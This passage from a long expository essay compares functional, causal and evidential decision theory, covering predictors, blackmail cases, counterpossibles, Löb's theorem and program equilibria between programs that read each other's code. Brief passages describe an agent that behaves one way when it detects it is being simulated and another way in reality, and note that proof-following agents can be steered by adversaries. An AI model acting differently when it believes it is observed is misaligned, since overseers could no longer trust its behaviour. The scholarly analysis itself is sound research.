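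In Chicken, the same mistake would lead a driver to go straight because she would like her opponent to have expected it. Gibbard contrasts the standard requirement on a rational strategy with a silly one. Under the standard requirement, no alternative may do better than the chosen strategy against the opponent's best reply to that chosen strategy. Under the silly one, the driver compares how each strategy does against the best reply to that strategy, as though her opponent could see her choice and respond.

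Each driver does best to do the opposite of the other, so going straight and swerving both meet the standard requirement, which therefore doesn't settle what to do. The silly requirement tells each driver to go straight, because with the payoffs given earlier it compares 4 for going straight with 1 for swerving. If both drivers follow it, they crash.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer arguments of this kind by saying that to suppose the opponent would have been surprised is to imagine the agent's act changing while her decision function still gives its old output. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048 displays 3159 while the sum remains 7336. The agent can do A only if her procedure outputs A, and if the opponent has an accurate model of that procedure, his model would then output A too.

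This answer may seem to prove too much. Gibbard's addition is also a computation, so it seems he could equally imagine it coming out as $130 everywhere, including on the examiner's answer sheet. A follower of FDT has to reply that what Gibbard marks depends on the sum and not the reverse, just as the termites don't depend on the homeowner's reply.

An opponent's forecast depends on the player's procedure if he reached it by working out what *she* would do. But the opponent in Gibbard's argument works out what is rational, which she is also trying to do. He is more like the examiner, who has the right answer whatever she writes. Gibbard's second sentence is therefore false of an opponent who only knows the correct theory of rationality, but it may be true of one who has modelled her.

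Applying FDT requires knowing which things depend on which. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a diagram of these dependencies is given, and say that how to draw one is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses a case from the philosopher Andy Egan in which the choice of diagram matters. A man can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. If being a psychopath is a matter of how one would act in various situations, then it depends on the output of his decision procedure, and he shouldn't press the button because doing so would make him a psychopath. But if it is a condition of the brain that influences how he acts, it doesn't depend on that output. Either diagram is consistent with the story.

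In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares says he thinks his decision procedure controls what follows from each place where it runs, including a predictor's model of him, though he doesn't think that he, as a whole person, can control the past. This is easier to believe than the claim that a whole person controls the past, but a critic can still ask why someone deciding what to do should take the procedure's point of view instead of his own.

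CDT's way of holding forecasts fixed also has an awkward consequence. In a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for him in the predicted city. The man values his life at $1,000 and can go to either city for free. For $1, he can buy a coin whose toss Death cannot predict and use it to choose the city. This would raise his chance of survival from zero to one half.

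A follower of CDT nevertheless treats Death's location as independent of his own choice. Whatever odds he gives to Death being in each city, at least one city seems to offer an even chance of survival or better, which is worth $500 or more. The coin offers an even chance but costs $1, so it is worth $499. He turns it down on two leading versions of CDT. This is a powerful case against ignoring the link between a choice and a forecast, but it doesn't show that the link has to be logical, because a follower of EDT would buy the coin.

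### Do people face such cases in daily life?

Soares argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that people constantly leak information about how they make decisions, and that others constantly use it. When he worked at Google, he occasionally needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project. He met each one in person and tailored his pitch slightly to his model of what would appeal to that person. He says this put them in situations like Newcomb's problem.

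Soares counts a problem as Newcomblike whenever knowledge of what someone will decide leaks into the environment, even imperfectly. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Newcomblike problems are the norm* objected that this is far too general, because it doesn't distinguish a predictor from the smoking lesion. Soares would need to show that the signals other people pick up would change if the person's disposition changed, not just that the two are correlated.

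DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, replies to three of Soares's other examples. In one, a person's trustworthiness affects both her actions and the fleeting expressions by which others judge her. DiGiovanni answers with the tickle defence. If she already knows how trustworthy she is and how she is thinking about the matter, she learns little more about her expressions from her final choice. Besides, seriously considering a betrayal may itself cause the expression that gives her away.

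The other two examples involve games of deception and job interviews. A poker player's face gives away her strategy, but keeping a straight face is an ordinary way of causing others to believe something. A job candidate who has resolved to be bold comes across as confident, so Soares concludes that she should resolve to be bold. DiGiovanni agrees, but says that the resolve causes the confidence. If a candidate hasn't made the resolve and catches herself being shy, acting boldly can't undo the impression she has already given, although it may improve the rest of the interview.

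Soares thinks that a follower of CDT who commits to being bold must use something other than causal reasoning during the interview. DiGiovanni replies that the commitment has already removed her other options, so she has nothing left to decide. This reply is convincing if the commitment binds her. If she has only made up her mind, she could still back out, so she faces Kavka's problem again.

One commenter objected that a poker player can try to look as though she won't fold, but that this is never quite the same as definitely not being about to fold. DiGiovanni answered that being a certain kind of person is a habit one cultivates, which affects other people through ordinary causation. DiGiovanni claims only that people probably know themselves well enough to remove the correlations that would matter to their choice. Some people surely don't, but even then, a correlation between someone's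 face and her later conduct would only be evidence. Logical dependence requires the other person's judgment to follow from the same reasoning as her choice.

The Google example fits that description better, because Soares was trying to work out how each team lead would respond to a particular pitch. But he presumably based his models on how they had behaved before. If he had noticed only that one of them liked projects that saved money, he could have predicted her approval without reproducing much of her reasoning.

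The table below compares the theories' verdicts. It assumes that predictors are accurate and that followers of EDT don't use the tickle defence.

| Case | CDT | EDT | Policy-level EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box | Take one box |
| Forecast from eye colour, own eyes unseen | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box | Take both boxes |
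| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| XOR Blackmail, refusers have older houses | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Baseball bets | Yankees | Red Sox | Yankees | Yankees |
| Mechanical Blackmail, after the threat | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Death and the coin | Don't buy (two leading versions) | Buy | Buy | Buy |

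## When does an opponent's prediction depend on your decision procedure?

A blackmailer might predict her victim's answer by simulating his brain, or from his nationality alone. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats the first prediction as depending on his decision procedure and the second as fixed. Most real predictions lie between these two, so what he can achieve by resolving to refuse, with nothing to enforce it, depends on where in that range predictions start to depend on his decision procedure.

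### Four ways to predict someone

A blackmailer's prediction depends most closely on her victim's decision procedure when she runs a copy of him. To learn how he would respond to a threat she hasn't made, she has to show the copy a convincing one. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) describes an agent that can tell when it is in a simulation. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if simulated and both if real, and gets $1,001,000. A blackmail victim with the same ability could refuse in the simulation but pay if he received a real threat anyway.

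An opponent might instead reason about your decision procedure without running it. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same order, and someone who knows what sorting is can predict that order without following the steps of either program. The opponent's prediction depends on your procedure if she would have reached a different conclusion had the procedure given a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for mistakes in her prediction. An imperfect model of your procedure weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it.

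She might instead look up how he treated earlier blackmailers. A follower of FDT could say that even this fixed record depends on his decision procedure, if the same procedure produced it when facing the same question. That condition is hard to meet, since people change and so do the threats they face. Schwarz raises a related difficulty, asking whether we may hold FDT's answers to other problems fixed when we suppose that it gave a different answer to one. If we may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of doing something else in another situation.

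Finally, she might rely on a crude cue such as nationality. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. She doesn't consider how anyone reasons, so her prediction about a Scot would be the same even if he decided to take both boxes.

| How she forecasts | Does FDT's link hold? |
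|---|---|
| Runs a copy | Yes, if the copy faces the same question |
| Reasons about his procedure | Yes, to the extent that she reasons accurately |
| Extrapolates from his record | Only if the same procedure produced the record in relevantly similar cases |
| Reads a crude cue | No, unless the cue itself depends on the procedure |

MacAskill thinks this table counts against FDT. A predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, and most ways of predicting that well don't involve anything like a model of the agent. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes in most versions of the problem that was meant to motivate it.

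In comments on MacAskill's essay, the AI researcher Abram Demski is willing to accept some of these verdicts. FDT already recommends taking one box in the version with transparent boxes, where evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking two, so it would not be surprising if FDT also recommended two boxes in some cases where EDT recommends one. This position is consistent, but MacAskill can fairly say that few people who favour one box first ask how the predictor works.

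Demski also suggests that a prediction based on a crude cue may depend slightly on the agent's decision procedure. Suppose a predictor expects each Scot to choose as most Scots do, and one Scot in ten heard a fairy tale as a child that shapes how they think about the boxes. If one of the Scots who heard it imagines her reasoning coming out differently, she should perhaps imagine everyone who heard it choosing differently. That would change the prediction about her if the other nine-tenths are evenly split, but not if they favour one box by two to one.

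*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* remarks that Scots who understood this predictor would take both boxes and also get the million. They could keep getting it only until she updated her statistics. If those statistics came from people who all reasoned alike, their shared reasoning would determine the cue, and followers of FDT would then have a reason to take one box.

### How likely must the link be?

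An agent often won't know which kind of predictor she faces. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes weighting a possible link between her decision and the prediction by the probability that the link is real. In Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the predictor has modelled the agent perfectly, and suppose that otherwise the contents of box B don't depend on her reasoning. Taking only box B gains her p × $1,000,000 on average and costs her $1,000, so she should do it if p is above 0.1%.

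Let p be the probability that the blackmailer has modelled her victim perfectly, and suppose that she otherwise threatens everyone. Then 1 − p replaces the error rate in the earlier blackmail calculation, so the victim should refuse only if p is above 99.9%. He has to be nearly certain that her prediction depends on his decision procedure, whereas a small probability of such dependence is enough to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

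Under the proposal, an agent facing a shrewd human with good instincts should usually take both boxes, because gut instinct is limited. The same arithmetic casts doubt on this conclusion. With the usual stakes, it would be right only if the chance of a real link were below one in a thousand, or if the human were responding to something other than the agent's eventual choice.

### Can a cue become a model by small steps?

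MacAskill's next objection starts with a brain state that inclines people to take one box and also, by some blind mechanism, causes money to appear in it. This is a mere correlation, like the smoking lesion, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill then adds a person to the mechanism, who looks at the brain state, sees that it will lead to one-boxing, and puts the money in. He presumes that a follower of FDT would now take one box, and asks why it should matter that the influence passes through a person.

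Many cases fall in between. The person might only half understand what she is doing, or the mechanism might become more complicated in tiny steps until it resembled a predictor. At some point, a trivial physical change would have to switch the advice from taking two boxes to taking one.

*The omnizoid heighn FDT debate 5* denies that adding the person creates any dependence. That seems right if she only reads the brain state, without working out what its owner will decide. But this argument doesn't help with the intermediate cases.

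Demski answers that a tiny change can reverse the advice of any theory of choice, such as when one option is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1. Causal decision theory (CDT) can also change its advice when an agent becomes slightly more confident about what causes what.

In those cases, however, the advice switches where the two options are almost equally good, so a mistake there loses almost nothing. If FDT's dependence began all at once, the value of taking one box could jump by a million dollars after a change too small to notice. Demski's reply therefore works only if dependence comes in degrees. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) mention the idea that an agent fully controls exact copies of itself and that its control drops off sharply for things less like it. They ask how this would work but offer no answer. Treating p in the earlier calculation as a degree of dependence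 would remove the jump, because the advice would switch at 0.1%, where the two options are equally good, but nobody has said how to measure that degree.

### Which function does a calculator compute?

Dependence would be even harder to measure if no fact settled what a physical system computes. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is just like an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't, so it displays −4 for 2 + 2. The machine is simply adding if people in that country use a minus sign to mean "positive", but if they use it to mean "negative", it is adding and then reversing the sign.

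MacAskill thinks that whether two physical processes compute the same function depends on how we interpret their outputs, and that no further fact settles it. The same would be true of an agent and a simulation of her, so FDT would tell her to take one box under one interpretation and two under another. He also worries that the function could be found in too many places. If some process in the US economy matched the agent's procedure under a suitable interpretation, she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

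*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replies that the agent doesn't need the two functions to be identical. She needs a reliable way to translate between them. Let f be the function one system computes and g the other's. The systems match if there is a reversible relabelling s of the inputs and another, t, of the outputs, such that

g(s(x)) = t(f(x))

for every input x that matters. The two calculators match however people read the minus sign, since adding or removing it turns either display into the other. An agent following the proposal starts with what CDT recommends, looks for processes in the world that match her own decision-making, and works out what she would gain by choosing as if she set both. If she finds no match she can use, she does what CDT recommends.

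If an agent invents a relabelling after seeing the outputs of two systems, she can match almost any pair, even her brain and the economy. If she fixes the relabelling in advance and it keeps working on new inputs, it reflects a real regularity. Under the proposal, she therefore looks for inputs on which the two systems might disagree, and uses randomised trials to check whether a supposed predictor is tracking decisions or only a gene that correlates with them.

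This proposal handles the calculator case and, for practical purposes, the economy case. Its drawback is that dependence is then determined partly by what an agent can discover, so under the proposal agents with different abilities may rightly decide differently. It also gives little help to a man who receives a single blackmail letter, because he can't run trials on the woman who sent it.

Demski replies that people who think suffering depends on what a brain computes already need facts about which computations are taking place. He agrees that an account on which almost everything computes almost everything would fail.

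### Supposing the impossible

Even if everyone agreed on which systems compute a function, a victim who refuses would still have to suppose that his procedure had output "pay" to evaluate paying. Philosophers call this kind of impossible "what if" a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

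They consider a way to avoid supposing the impossible. The agent could ask what would happen if she used a different procedure, which is possible. But the predictor modelled the procedure she actually has. For the forecast to match her choice, she would have to imagine that everyone who models her procedure forecasts as if it behaved like the other one, which is again impossible.

Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, doubts that anyone can reason this way. Mathematicians do reason from impossible suppositions, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime and deduce a contradiction. But they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. On that model, if the victim's procedure had output "pay", the blackmailer would have both threatened him and left him alone. Schwarz says that FDT is "doomed" if its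 suppositions work like this.

He also argues that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent. Suppose she treats it as certain, for the sake of argument, that her procedure outputs A. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, since otherwise she couldn't calculate anything. But arithmetic implies that the procedure outputs B. Someone with coherent probabilities is certain of whatever follows from her certainties, so she would also have to be certain of B, and the probabilities of two incompatible outputs would add up to 2. This undermines the FDT paper's claim that a theorem by James Joyce applies to FDT. The theorem derives expected utility maximization from simpler principles of rational preference, but it assumes that supposing something leaves probabilities coherent.

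MacAskill illustrates the same complaint with arithmetic. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so when he tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he imagines one without atoms or electrons. Imagining such a world doesn't help him decide how many boxes to take.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false" without knowing whether those claims are contradictory. FDT only requires reasoning about how a forecast would change if the procedure's output changed, and people handle this narrow kind of counterpossible fairly well in daily life.

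The reply is convincing about someone who hasn't finished deliberating, because she doesn't yet know what her procedure outputs and can consider either answer without contradiction. It is less convincing about a reasoner who has already worked out the answer and must suppose it to be otherwise. Researchers have made some progress on the first case with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It doesn't require certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. Demski considers this a substantial answer to the worry about coherence, but says it has so far produced only something close in spirit to EDT, which asks what an agent should expect on *learning* that her procedure outputs A.

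Demski says the problem would be damning if some other theory could avoid it, but he doesn't think any can. If physics is mathematical, then a follower of CDT who imagines acting differently also imagines a mathematical falsehood. The premise about physics is controversial, and Demski doesn't expect readers to accept it readily.

Schwarz wonders why FDT needs impossible suppositions at all. The agent could instead suppose that she is *the kind of agent who chooses A in this situation*, which is an ordinary possibility because such agents could exist. This may be enough to explain how a victim's resolve could influence a blackmailer who has studied him, since the blackmailer would probably have noticed if the victim were the kind of man who pays. It doesn't obviously work for an isolated twin, who could stay the same while we imagine the agent being different, so explaining how a resolve could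 influence the twin probably does require impossible suppositions.

### The five-and-ten problem

Computer scientists face this difficulty when they try to program an agent that reasons about its own choices. Suppose a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed only to maximize its money. If it assigns probability 1 to taking the $10, it must assign probability 0 to taking the $5, and the standard formula for how much money to expect if it took the $5 becomes 0/0.

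Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that uses proofs instead of this formula. The program has access to its own code and the rule that determines its payoff. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the program takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and takes the $10 if the search ends without one.

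This can go wrong with the statement P: "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0."

1. Suppose that P has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds it.
2. Since $5 is more than $0, the program takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, and logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its supposition is false, so the second half is true as well.
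4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this much about itself.

By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof, and a program that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

The program concludes that taking the $10 bill would get it nothing. This is true only because the program never takes the bill, and logic counts an "if-then" statement as true whenever the "if" part is false. Every step of the reasoning is valid, so more thinking wouldn't correct the mistake. A programmed blackmail victim could make the same mistake by proving that refusing leads to ruin and then never refusing.

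*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an agent that goes along with proofs about its own actions can be led to do anything, whether it finds the proof itself or an opponent shows it one. The remedy it reports is to make the agent defy such proofs. For example, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 would take the $10 if it ever proved that it would take the $5. If its logic is consistent, it can then never find such a proof.

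Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar defence against a predictor who announces her forecast. She can't announce an accurate forecast to someone who always does the opposite of what she predicts. But if he tends to act as she says he will, she can steer him by choosing which forecast to announce.

Another proposed repair is to make the agent somewhat uncertain about what it will do. The formula can then be used, but it can still give bad answers. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end in disaster because it would be insane if it did so, and it therefore keeps going left.

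The agent could instead try each option at random now and then, and would soon learn what a $10 bill is worth. Against a predictor, though, an unpredictable act can have different results from a predictable one. An excellent judge of character turns away a job applicant who would steal as a matter of course, but she may hire one who would steal only in rare, random lapses, because she may not foresee them.

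DiGiovanni quotes an example from Garrabrant in which this misleads a learner. The learner plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against an opponent that tries to imitate it, and both begin by cooperating. The opponent can't foresee the learner's random defections, so the learner does better in those rounds than when it cooperates. It therefore defects more often, the opponent comes to expect this, and both end up defecting. The learner never finds out that the opponent's behaviour follows the learner's policy, because it learns only from rounds in which the opponent couldn't predict its move.

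More recent proposals change the logic or restrict how the agent uses it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and offers two new ones in which Löb's theorem doesn't arise. These logics would block the proof above, but an agent would still need a way to evaluate acts it knows it won't perform. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* speculates about separating impossible worlds that are still usable from those that contradictions have made unusable, but acknowledges that FDT doesn't yet have the axioms this would require.

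*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* takes a less ambitious approach. It gives the agent fixed rules for finding matches and evaluating options, so that it never pursues an impossible supposition far enough to reach a contradiction. It admits that a predictor who rewarded the agent for choosing its second-best option would defeat these rules. (Programs that can read each other's code allow a more exact treatment, and there Löb's theorem turns out to be useful.)

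People have no trouble taking the $10. Someone asked what would happen if they took the $5 might say something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind", and still take the $10. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that this kind of reasoning is possible in practice. But no one has yet described in general terms how people do it, and until someone does, FDT's advice is clear only when the dependence is obvious.

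### How alike must two reasoners be?

An opponent's prediction clearly depends on your decision procedure if the opponent is your exact twin. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter hoped that shared rationality, a much weaker condition, would be enough. In *Scientific American* in 1983, he argued that rational people facing the same problem should expect to reach the same answer simply because they are rational, and should therefore choose the answer that is best if everyone gives it. He called this superrationality.

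Hofstadter tried a prisoner's dilemma on twenty of his friends. Each chose once, without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice was played against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, both players got $3 if they both cooperated and $1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the other got nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

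Hofstadter's friends were clever and faced identical instructions, but they still made different choices. Even if the six cooperators had been linked so that their choices always matched, they would have done better to defect together, earning $19 each. With everyone else defecting, a linked group would need at least eight members to do better by cooperating, and a group of eight would earn $21 each.

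A small group or a weak connection matters more when the stakes are higher. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the stakes are high enough that an agent has reason to cooperate if there is even a 0.1% chance that the other's choice follows from the same reasoning as hers.

DiGiovanni argues that two strangers don't necessarily create this link by both adopting FDT, because they can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure. They may describe their situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts when the full calculation is too hard. Any of these differences could lead them to different choices, and then neither can assume that changing her own answer would change the other's.

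DiGiovanni thinks it is reasonable to expect capable reasoners to converge on the best procedure for many problems, as they do for long division, but doubts that they will for bargaining. How well a bargaining method works depends on the opponent. Agents who have faced different opponents, or expect to, may learn different methods, and each agent may be very good at bargaining with the kind of opponent it knows.

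The distinction also weakens one of Schwarz's counterexamples to FDT. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have children. But if his father accepted the same theory but applied it to his own life and evidence, the son's reasoning may have little connection with his father's. A defender of FDT who uses this reply must also give up the hope that strangers can cooperate just because they have read the same paper. The example still counts against FDT if the two men did reason in the same way.

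Copies of a language model are closer to twins than any two people are. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld, Cooper, Kodama and colleagues (2024) tested models that are now old. Some questions had answers that all decision theorists would accept, and others asked what the model would choose in cases where theorists disagree. Models that did better on the first kind tended to give answers more favourable to EDT on the second. Since EDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, a model's preference for one-boxing or cooperating doesn't show which of the two theories its reasoning resembles.

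In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a game over several rounds in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pool. They told some models that the other players were AI agents, and others that they were playing against themselves. This difference significantly changed how much the models contributed. But in a game with several rounds, players also have an ordinary reason to cooperate, because others may respond in the next round. A single round between copies that cannot communicate would be a cleaner test of logical dependence. Even then, the copies might choose differently, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and because the copies may have read different things beforehand.

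## What do models of programs that read each other show?

It is hard to say exactly what a person's decision procedure is, let alone whether an opponent has modelled it. Both questions can have exact answers for computer programs, so some researchers study games in which each player writes a program to choose their move. The programs receive each other's code, and each then outputs a move.

In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Oesterheld describes a prisoner's dilemma that suits this setting. Each player can either defect by taking $1 for himself or cooperate by giving the other player $3.

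| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $3, $3 | $0, $4 |
| **Defect** | $4, $0 | $1, $1 |

If the players choose moves directly, each earns $1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Submitting programs instead can change this, because one program's move can depend on the other's code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

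### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In 1984, the economist Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Others rediscovered it, including Tennenholtz, whose *Program equilibrium* (2004) points out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

If Alice and Bob both submit this program, each gets $3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most $1, so he has no reason to switch. The same is true of Alice.

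Tennenholtz also proved a "folk theorem", a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a set of average payoffs can come from a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce those payoffs by choosing moves independently, possibly at random, and each player gets at least his minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is what he gets from his best reply when the others play to keep his payoff as low as possible. In the game above, the minimax payoff is $1.

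The outcome needn't be fair. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time, so the first gets $1.80 on average and the second gets $3.40. The first accepts this because the second's program would defect against anything less generous. The second could cooperate as little as one time in three, which would leave the first with exactly $1.

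The theorem doesn't settle the blackmail game either. Reading code makes commitments credible, but it doesn't determine who gets to make them. If each side submits a program that picks a complete plan, the victim's minimax payoff is −$1,000 and the blackmailer's is $0. There is therefore a program equilibrium in which the victim pays and another in which the blackmailer leaves him alone.

Exact matching has a more practical weakness. If Bob's program has one extra space, both programs defect. The same happens if Bob writes "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", although this is the same rule in a different order. Alice could list several acceptable texts, but she would have to think of them all beforehand.

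Checking for particular words in an opponent's code is no safer. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs did this. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway. Alice needs a program that can work out what Bob's program will do.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

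Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. Most people would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect, because each program seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. He reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) that all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

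The FairBots cooperate. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which is also behind the five-and-ten problem. Under this theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If B has a proof, then A is true, because the first FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of B.
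2. If A has a proof, then B is true, for the same reason.
3. Suppose that the combined statement "A and B" has a proof. Then A has a proof and B has a proof.
4. By steps 1 and 2, A and B are then both true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the two programs' code and on basic logic, so the system can prove their conclusion: "if 'A and B' has a proof, then 'A and B' is true".
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B".
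7. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

Step 6 follows from a short argument. Let P stand for "A and B". Logicians can construct a sentence S that amounts to "if S has a proof, then P is true". Suppose that S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Combining this with S gives a proof of P, and P is then true by step 5. So if S has a proof, P is true. This statement is equivalent to S, so the system has now proved S. Since S has a proof, P follows.

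The proof doesn't depend on cooperation being good for anyone. Oesterheld points out that it would also work with the labels swapped. Two programs that defect if they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect. Filan compares this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, where the program's author has to choose the right one.

Two FairBots are also in equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) confirms. A player who replaces his FairBot can get $3 from the other FairBot only by submitting a program that cooperates with it, and otherwise gets at most $1. Unlike exact copies, FairBots can cooperate when they are written in different programming languages and, within limits, when they use different proof systems.

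FairBot earns $3 against a program that always cooperates, when it could have earned $4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. Its search for the second proof needs a slightly stronger proof system. Proving that FairBot would defect against a constant defector requires showing that FairBot's search will fail, which in turn requires assuming that FairBot's proof system is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

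Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting unconditional cooperators is wise. Bob might pick his program at random from a series in which the first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with those that cooperate with the second, and so on. If Alice's program defects against the first, the second won't cooperate with it.

The FairBots of Barasz and colleagues can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that stop after checking every proof of up to *k* characters. If *k* is too small, two such FairBots defect, but above some threshold they cooperate. The two programs can have different limits and different code, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof within its limit that the other will cooperate, and allows longer proofs when the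 other's code is longer.

A proof search is still of little use against an opponent that nobody can prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network.

### Cooperating by simulation

Alice could instead have her program run Bob's program and copy its move. But if Bob's program does the same, hers runs his, which runs hers, and neither finishes. Tennenholtz avoided this by allowing only programs without loops. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows any program but reduces a player's payoff for each step their program takes, and sets the payoff to zero if the program never stops.

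Oesterheld (2018) found a simpler solution in *Robust program equilibrium*. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates regardless of its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. He compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Suppose that Alice and Bob both submit this program with ε = 5%. Alice's program usually simulates Bob's, which usually simulates Alice's, and so on. At each level there is a 5% chance that the program cooperates without simulating, which ends the chain. Each program above it then copies that move, so both players cooperate in the real game. The chance that a chain reaches *n* simulations is 0.95 to the power *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain is certain to end. It takes (1 − ε)/ε = 19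 simulations on average, and 100 or more only about 0.6% of the time.

Bob has good reason not to submit a program that defects. If his program cooperates with probability q, Alice's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so his average payoff in dollars is:

(1 − q) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)q] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q

This rises with q as long as ε is below two thirds. With ε at 5%, a program that always defects earns him $1.15 and one that always cooperates earns him $3. Against a constant defector, Alice averages 95 cents instead of $1 because her program occasionally trusts blindly.

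The method fails against a program that cooperates only in simulations, like the agent described earlier that takes one box only in simulations.

A program that uses proof can also cooperate with one that uses simulation, even if their programmers never agreed on a method. For example, a variant of FairBot could cooperate if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will too". This is easy to prove about Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates without checking the other program or simulates it and copies its move. Both programs therefore cooperate.

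With three players the scheme fails, because each program has two others to simulate. At ε = 5%, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the number can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. This recovers nearly everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. They also proved that programs that work by simulation can't achieve all of it without shared random numbers.

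### Commitments that respond to commitments

Similar results don't require programs. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) starts from everyday conditional commitments, such as a shop's promise to match any competitor's price. Careless promises of this kind can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both.

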